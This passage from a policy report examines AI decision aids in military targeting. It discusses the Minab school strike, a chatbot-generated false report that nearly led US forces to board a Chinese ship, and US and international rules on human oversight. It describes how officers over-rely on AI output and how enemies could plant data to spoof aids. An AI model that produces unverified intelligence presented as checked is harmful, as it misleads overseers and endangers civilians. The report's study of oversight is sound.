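These accounts could both be true. The officials quoted in March were mainly addressing whether AI had chosen the school by mistake. The review, as reported, suggests that the military had let AI replace some of the human work that might have caught the old listing. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because it is more recent and draws on people involved in the review. Still, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause mattered without the review document.

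The Pentagon has been slow to release its findings on the Iran school strike. It started an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members, but by July it had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded that month that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff not to release the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which retells another Bloomberg story.

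The delay affects training as well as accountability. An instructor basing an exercise on Minab needs to know what the officers saw on their screens, whether the listing was dated and who could have asked for vetting. The reported response has been more technical. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times story, and some targeting experts hope that automated comparisons with services such as Google Maps will flag similar errors. No account describes a change in how officers learn to check targets.

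### How many people died in Minab

The death tolls differ, partly because sources counted at different times and sometimes counted different things. PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives the highest single figure. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives two others, one from Minab's prosecutor and one from independent investigators. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the figure from a United Nations fact-finding mission.

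| Who counted or reported | Deaths in Minab |
|---|---|
| PressTV | 168 |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Independent investigators, in Shalev | 157, including 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| UN mission, in YAC News | At least 156 |

The prosecutor's list of victims, as given by Shalev, adds up to 155, one fewer than the total. Erfan says different reports range from 150 to 175. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives at least 178 for two strikes, which matches the UN mission's 156 in Minab plus 22 at a sports centre in Lamerd.

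The UN mission also concluded that the school building itself had been the target (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base next door had gone astray. This fits the database explanation, because officers can aim precisely at a building while believing it is something else. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a finding that *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) also reports. Minab has since prompted calls for new rules.

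### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

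*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed retelling. An analyst for Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

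Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows where it came from. After that second step, though, the finished report looked like any other, so the officers who received it had little reason to suspect that nobody had verified its main claim. Torres (2026) adds, in the secondhand account *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, that the analyst sent the report on without checking it further.

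The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft had already taken off. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying.

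Accounts differ slightly on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report, while Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials. The Jerusalem Post may have confused the person who found the error with the analyst who used the chatbot, since it describes both in nearly the same words.

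All the accounts agree that people caught the error before anyone boarded. The useful check was going back to the intelligence behind the report instead of judging whether the report looked sound. It isn't known why the officials did this. They may have had a routine for reviewing operations that risk war, or one person may have had doubts. A routine would probably work again, but the military couldn't count on another person having the same doubts.

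The check also came very late. If an officer had opened the manifest before the report circulated, the military might never have launched the aircraft. According to Schuler, military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output. Torres writes that several sources said younger analysts relied on such tools uncritically. This is only the sources' impression, but it suggests that younger analysts might need training first.

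The public knows about this near miss only because four people spoke to journalists. Militaries probably have other cases in which someone caught an AI error in time. Instructors could learn from them which checks work, and not only which ones failed in disasters.

### What training could have prevented

| Case | Main type of error | What officer training might have done | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
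| Vincennes | Wrongful rejection, with little time | Made the crew more likely to reread the altitude | A clearer display |
| Patriot | Over-reliance, with little time | Prepared crews for false alarms | Better software rules, working links, safer launch settings |
| Lavender, if the officers' account is right | Lack of time and over-reliance | Very little | Longer reviews and different orders |
| Minab | Bad data, with over-reliance reported | Led someone to ask how old the listing was | Linked databases, compulsory vetting, more staff |
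| Chinese ship | Over-reliance | Led the analyst to check the manifest | A rule on verifying and marking AI output |

The Chinese ship is the strongest case for training. No account suggests that the analyst had only seconds, and officials later found the error in intelligence the military already held. An analyst who had practised with a chatbot that misread cargo lists might have caught it at the start, since seeing one wrong diagnosis helped the Berlin students catch a later one. The analyst's task was different from the students', so the size of the benefit is a guess, and some analysts would still miss the error. Requiring a second person to open the original source before such a report leaves the office would protect against those misses.

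Training might also have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The board of inquiry named the crew's training as a cause and thought a short wait would probably have prevented the shootdown. But a crew that always waits to see whether a label changes will sometimes delay firing at a real missile, so officers would have to learn when to wait, such as when a track matches the path of aircraft returning to a nearby base. The F/A-18 case depended more on the launch settings. Training could have taught the crew what "ready" meant in automatic mode, but requiring a separate command to fire would have been more reliable than expecting everyone to remember.

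The Vincennes crew needed practice in questioning a shared belief. A designated officer could have read the aircraft's altitude aloud twice, 20 seconds apart, to show whether it was climbing or descending. An altitude display with an up or down arrow would have given the whole room the same information without anyone having to ask, and would have worked for a tired crew too.

Training would have helped least with the practice that the officers described in Gaza. An officer who knows that 20 seconds is too short needs more time, or the authority to refuse a target when there isn't enough, rather than more knowledge of AI. Commanders could benefit from training on what a 10% error rate means across thousands of names, but the reported decision to accept that rate was about how many wrongful deaths were tolerable, not how well the software worked.

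Minab is harder to classify. A targeting officer could have asked when someone had last confirmed what the building was, and public images would have identified it even though the officer could not access the analyst's note. If each check took ten minutes, 1,000 fixed targets would take about 167 hours, which 20 people could finish in little more than eight hours. The military had far longer than that to prepare its list. But teaching officers to ask would achieve little if their headquarters had cut the staff who could answer. Linking the analyst's tool to the database would also have helped, even if the officer never thought to ask.

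No account of these cases attributes the error to enemy spoofing. The false signals in the Vincennes and Patriot cases arose from the equipment and how people used it. The Minab listing was out of date, and as far as anyone has reported, the chatbot misidentified the cargo by itself. The disputed claims about Lavender concern its error rate and the speed of review. These cases don't show that spoofing is rare, because people may never discover a successful deception.

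An enemy could cause similar errors on purpose. If someone had planted a forged manifest for the Chinese ship, officials who checked the chatbot's report against it would have found that the two agreed. They would have needed another source, such as a port inspection or a photograph of the loading, to learn that the cargo was harmless.

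## What rules on human oversight ask of a trained officer

Governments' rules on military AI mostly rely on a trained person who can refuse what a machine proposes. But the most detailed rules apply to weapons and leave out much of the software that helps officers decide what to attack. Even where a rule applies, the person with the right to refuse may lack the time or information to use it well.

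### The US directive and its training clauses

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows an autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, to select and engage targets without someone approving each attack. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore went beyond the text in claiming that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

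The directive requires each military service to certify that operators are trained in a weapon's capabilities and procedures, so that they can exercise this judgement. The services must also teach operators and commanders how the weapon's autonomy works and its limits in realistic conditions, including under "possible adversary actions". The directive's definition of failure lists jamming, spoofing and decoys. On paper, US forces must already prepare people for an enemy who interferes with an autonomous weapon.

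Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before units may use them. These officials must verify that the training has been shown to let people exercise judgement, a stronger test than certifying that they took a course. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive also doesn't specify how many wrong targets an operator must catch to pass.

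The directive covers only weapon systems. It applies to software that finds and prioritises targets when that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected. It apparently doesn't apply when the same software runs on a staff officer's screen and sends targets to whichever battery is free. The directive may therefore require the operator of a missile launcher to learn about decoys, but not the officer who sends the launcher its targets.

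CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating targeting software as itself a weapon. Its proposed definition covers any software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". That would still exclude an aid that needs a person's approval for every target, although the same article says the directive should cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill. Just Security favours tighter definitions within the existing framework, because people routinely confuse autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

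In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have been published by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset those risks if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement.

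### Rules that also cover decision aids

The memorandum applies to AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so it covers decision aids. It called for a national security AI curriculum within 120 days to train people to follow the rules when using AI and keep up with its capabilities and limitations. The training clause doesn't mention enemy deception. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command". The obligations listed in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken targets.

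In June, a Senate committee proposed more specific rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let people intervene, end an operation or take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

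The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, contains the clause closest to officer training outside US law. States that endorse it agree to train people who use military AI, and people who approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision aids as well as weapons, but it isn't legally binding. It mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, algorithm aversion, so an army could follow the clause by teaching officers to distrust every label, which would make that aversion worse.

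The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also applies to defence AI in general. It requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires the design to support this. Such principles still have to be turned into instructions for units. In Australia, The Cove, the army's professional development site, has published five draft unit procedures for AI targeting. Formal doctrine does not yet provide such procedures.

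A United Nations expert group is drafting a text on weapons that choose and attack targets without human operation. A 2025 version called for human judgement and control suited to the context. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

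Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what such a text would mean for algorithmic warfare. It would probably mean little for decision aids, because an officer who approves a target list drawn up by software is a human operator, however briefly the officer looks at the list.

| Text | Status | Covers decision aids? | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|
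| Department of Defense directive | In force | Only within a weapon system | Training in the weapon's limits, including under enemy action |
| White House memorandum | In force | Yes | General training in AI's capabilities and limits |
| Senate draft described by the Arms Control Association | Proposed in June 2026 | Yes | Appropriate human judgement |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Not binding | Yes | Training to understand limits and reduce automation bias |
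| UK policy | National policy | Yes | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs |
| UN expert group's text | Draft | No | Human judgement and control |

The United States and China have made much shorter statements. In 2024, they jointly declared that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written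 statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Even a written requirement for human involvement would be met by an officer who approved an AI recommendation in 20 seconds.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that people who call for a human in the loop probably imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983, this Soviet officer correctly judged that a computer's warning of a US missile launch was false, and didn't alert his superiors. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the few the computer had shown. He had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the computer, and a few minutes to think about it.

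An officer supervising a decision aid needs enough time to make a check that could change the decision. Rechecking a label takes seconds, but sending a patrol may take an hour. The US directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. A commander could set a minimum for each kind of target and reduce the number of targets when the staff can't meet it.

The officer also needs information from a source the enemy hasn't corrupted. The directive calls for data sources that the relevant people can see and audit. This would help an officer discover that two reports came from the same drone, but it wouldn't provide an independent source to check them against.

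The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command. But an operator who can be blamed for accepting a bad target, and who must prove it is bad before refusing it, has responsibility without much authority to refuse. A headquarters could look for this problem in its records. If an aid is right 95% of the time and an officer has accepted all of its last 1,000 recommendations, about 50 of them were wrong. The commander should find out why the officer never refused. Setting a quota for refusals would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by rejecting good advice.

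The directive does most to ensure that officers know a weapon's limits. Officers also need to know the limits of the aid they are using and where its claims came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

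Finally, an officer who refuses to rely on an aid needs another way to do the job. The directive requires clear procedures for turning a weapon's functions off, and the Senate draft calls for manual control. A headquarters needs more than an off switch, because a commander whose staff hasn't practised another method may keep using a doubtful aid.

### Can individuals make up for a bad process?

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that keeping a human in the loop is no solution. People introduce their own errors, for example through automation bias, and AI spreads the effects of bad data faster. In Crootof's view, the main fault in the Minab school strike was the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. An officer reviewing one target can't slow a campaign, connect two databases or rehire staff. Under the previous administration, the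 Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but it later eliminated their positions.

Crootof offers the Vincennes as an example of deference to a machine, but the Navy found that the crew misread correct data. The general argument doesn't depend on that case, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an aid makes 100 wrong recommendations, and officers have the time and independent information to check only a third of them. Suppose also that training raises the share of errors they catch, when they can check, from 60% to 90%.

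| Wrong recommendations stopped, out of 100 | Officers can check a third | Officers can check all |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 20 | 60 |
| With the training | 30 | 90 |

Better working conditions alone stop 40 more errors and training alone stops ten more, so an army that could afford only one should choose better conditions. But once officers can check everything, training stops 30 more errors instead of ten. Money spent on training is therefore partly wasted if the headquarters gives officers no chance to use what they learned.

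Crootof argues that a better process can reduce most of the difficulties, if its design allows for the strengths and weaknesses of both people and AI and the institution is committed to it. As evidence that care needn't reduce effectiveness, Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents. It found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the precautions caused the success, because more skilful units might have both harmed fewer civilians and completed more missions.

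According to Keating, Palantir upgraded Maven after Minab so that it would re-review the intelligence behind a target before recommending it. Software can do this for every target, even on the busiest night, without anyone having to remember. The review could catch an outdated listing if it compares the listing with recent images. It would be less useful if an enemy had planted false data in both, and a person would then have to look for a source outside the system.

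Design and training can therefore cover some of each other's gaps, but commanders decide how many targets a headquarters tries to strike in a day, so they need training too. In an exercise, trainers could give a commander more targets than the staff can properly review, and assess whether the commander cuts the list, asks for more reviewers or lets the reviews get shorter.

Commanders may have little legal incentive to choose the slower options. Crootof notes that people are criminally liable for a war crime only if they acted wilfully, and that victims of accidents have no sure route to compensation. Crootof considers the high bar for crimes appropriate but proposes separate mechanisms to compensate civilians, which would also give militaries a reason to prevent accidents.

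### CSET's proposals

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has made the most practical proposals for decision aids. Its report *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) calls people "the last line of defense", but most of its recommendations concern how units are organised.

They want commanders to specify when, where and for what purpose a unit may use an aid. They compare this to the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that protects ships from missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews turn that setting on only under strict conditions. Of the proposals, limits on use best address tempo and bad data, because they can stop a staff from using an aid where nobody has time to check it. But they are harder to apply under attack, because a rule such as "don't use the aid when its data are corrupt" is useless to someone who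 can't tell whether the data are corrupt. A better rule would depend on something the staff can see. For example, it could allow the aid to nominate targets only while two separate sensors cover the area.

Probasco and colleagues also recommend classroom study followed by experience with the aid. Operators involved in lethal decisions could take tailored exams, and their unit commander would then formally qualify them. This goes further than the general curriculum in the White House memorandum because it concerns a particular aid and job. As described, though, the exam need not test operators against an enemy. In the Berlin experiments, people learned to catch mainly the kind of failure they had practised on, so an operator could pass an exam on ordinary errors and still be unprepared for spoofing. A qualification should also expire when the developers change the software substantially.

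Whole units would also need certification and frequent reassessment, because a qualified operator can join a staff whose habits discourage refusals. Units would log how they use the aid and share performance figures with data scientists and testers, who might notice a decline that no single shift could see.

Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, much as units have safety officers, to advise operators, pass on new findings and report incidents. The role could share a weakness with the safety officer's, because a junior captain with several other duties, whose career depends on a hurried commander, may not report that the commander's reviews are too short. The position would be stronger if the officer could report to someone outside the unit and suspend use of an aid.

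The final proposal is a central collection of incident reports, and the Senate committee's draft would create a similar one that includes near misses. But officers can report only the errors they notice. If 5% of the recommendations a unit accepts are wrong and its officers notice one in five of these, the error rate calculated from the reports will be 1%. Units could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of accepted recommendations each month against a source the aid didn't have.

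Commanders also shouldn't rank units by their number of reports, because that can punish honesty, and a unit with 12 reports may be safer than a unit with none. Probasco and colleagues want the military to consider publishing some reports, which could help other countries avoid harm and make them less likely to mistake an AI failure for aggression. The aborted boarding of the Chinese ship shows why that could matter. Reports of successful spoofing would need more secrecy.

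The CSET brief presents no trial of these measures and supports them largely by citing similar practices for other military risks. An army could test them by introducing AI officers and random audits in half of its units first, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

### When every strike is lawful

All of these measures are meant to prevent mistakes. But Yahli Shereshevsky, a researcher on the Israeli experiments, and the legal scholar Yuval Shany are concerned that AI may erode restraint in war even when every targeting decision is sound, because AI lets armies carry out lawful attacks on a much greater scale.

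The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Officers apply this test to one attack at a time. Suppose a staff can prepare ten strikes a day, and each is lawful but expected to kill one civilian. If an aid lets the staff prepare 100 such strikes a day, the expected deaths rise from ten a day to 100, although nobody has approved an unlawful strike. The staff's limited capacity had forced it to choose the targets that mattered most, a restraint that no rule required.

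Better aids could also reduce the harm from each strike, for example by finding an hour when a building is empty. If expected civilian deaths fell to one for every ten strikes, 100 strikes would kill no more civilians than ten did before. The hundredth target is also likely to matter less than the first, so officers who apply the legal test carefully should reject more targets as they go down the list. The concern is therefore strongest where the number of strikes grows faster than the harm from each one falls, and where reviewers treat every target as equally valuable.

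The Israeli experiments don't settle whether this happens, because participants judged proposed strikes individually and weren't deciding how large a campaign should be.

Training officers to catch an aid's errors would not address this problem, and a more accurate aid could make it worse by finding more lawful targets. A commander could address it by limiting the total civilian harm expected in a day or a campaign and requiring the staff to justify exceeding that limit. The staff would again have to choose which targets were worth attacking. The commander would have to keep the limit secret, because an enemy could otherwise place its forces among civilians to use it up.
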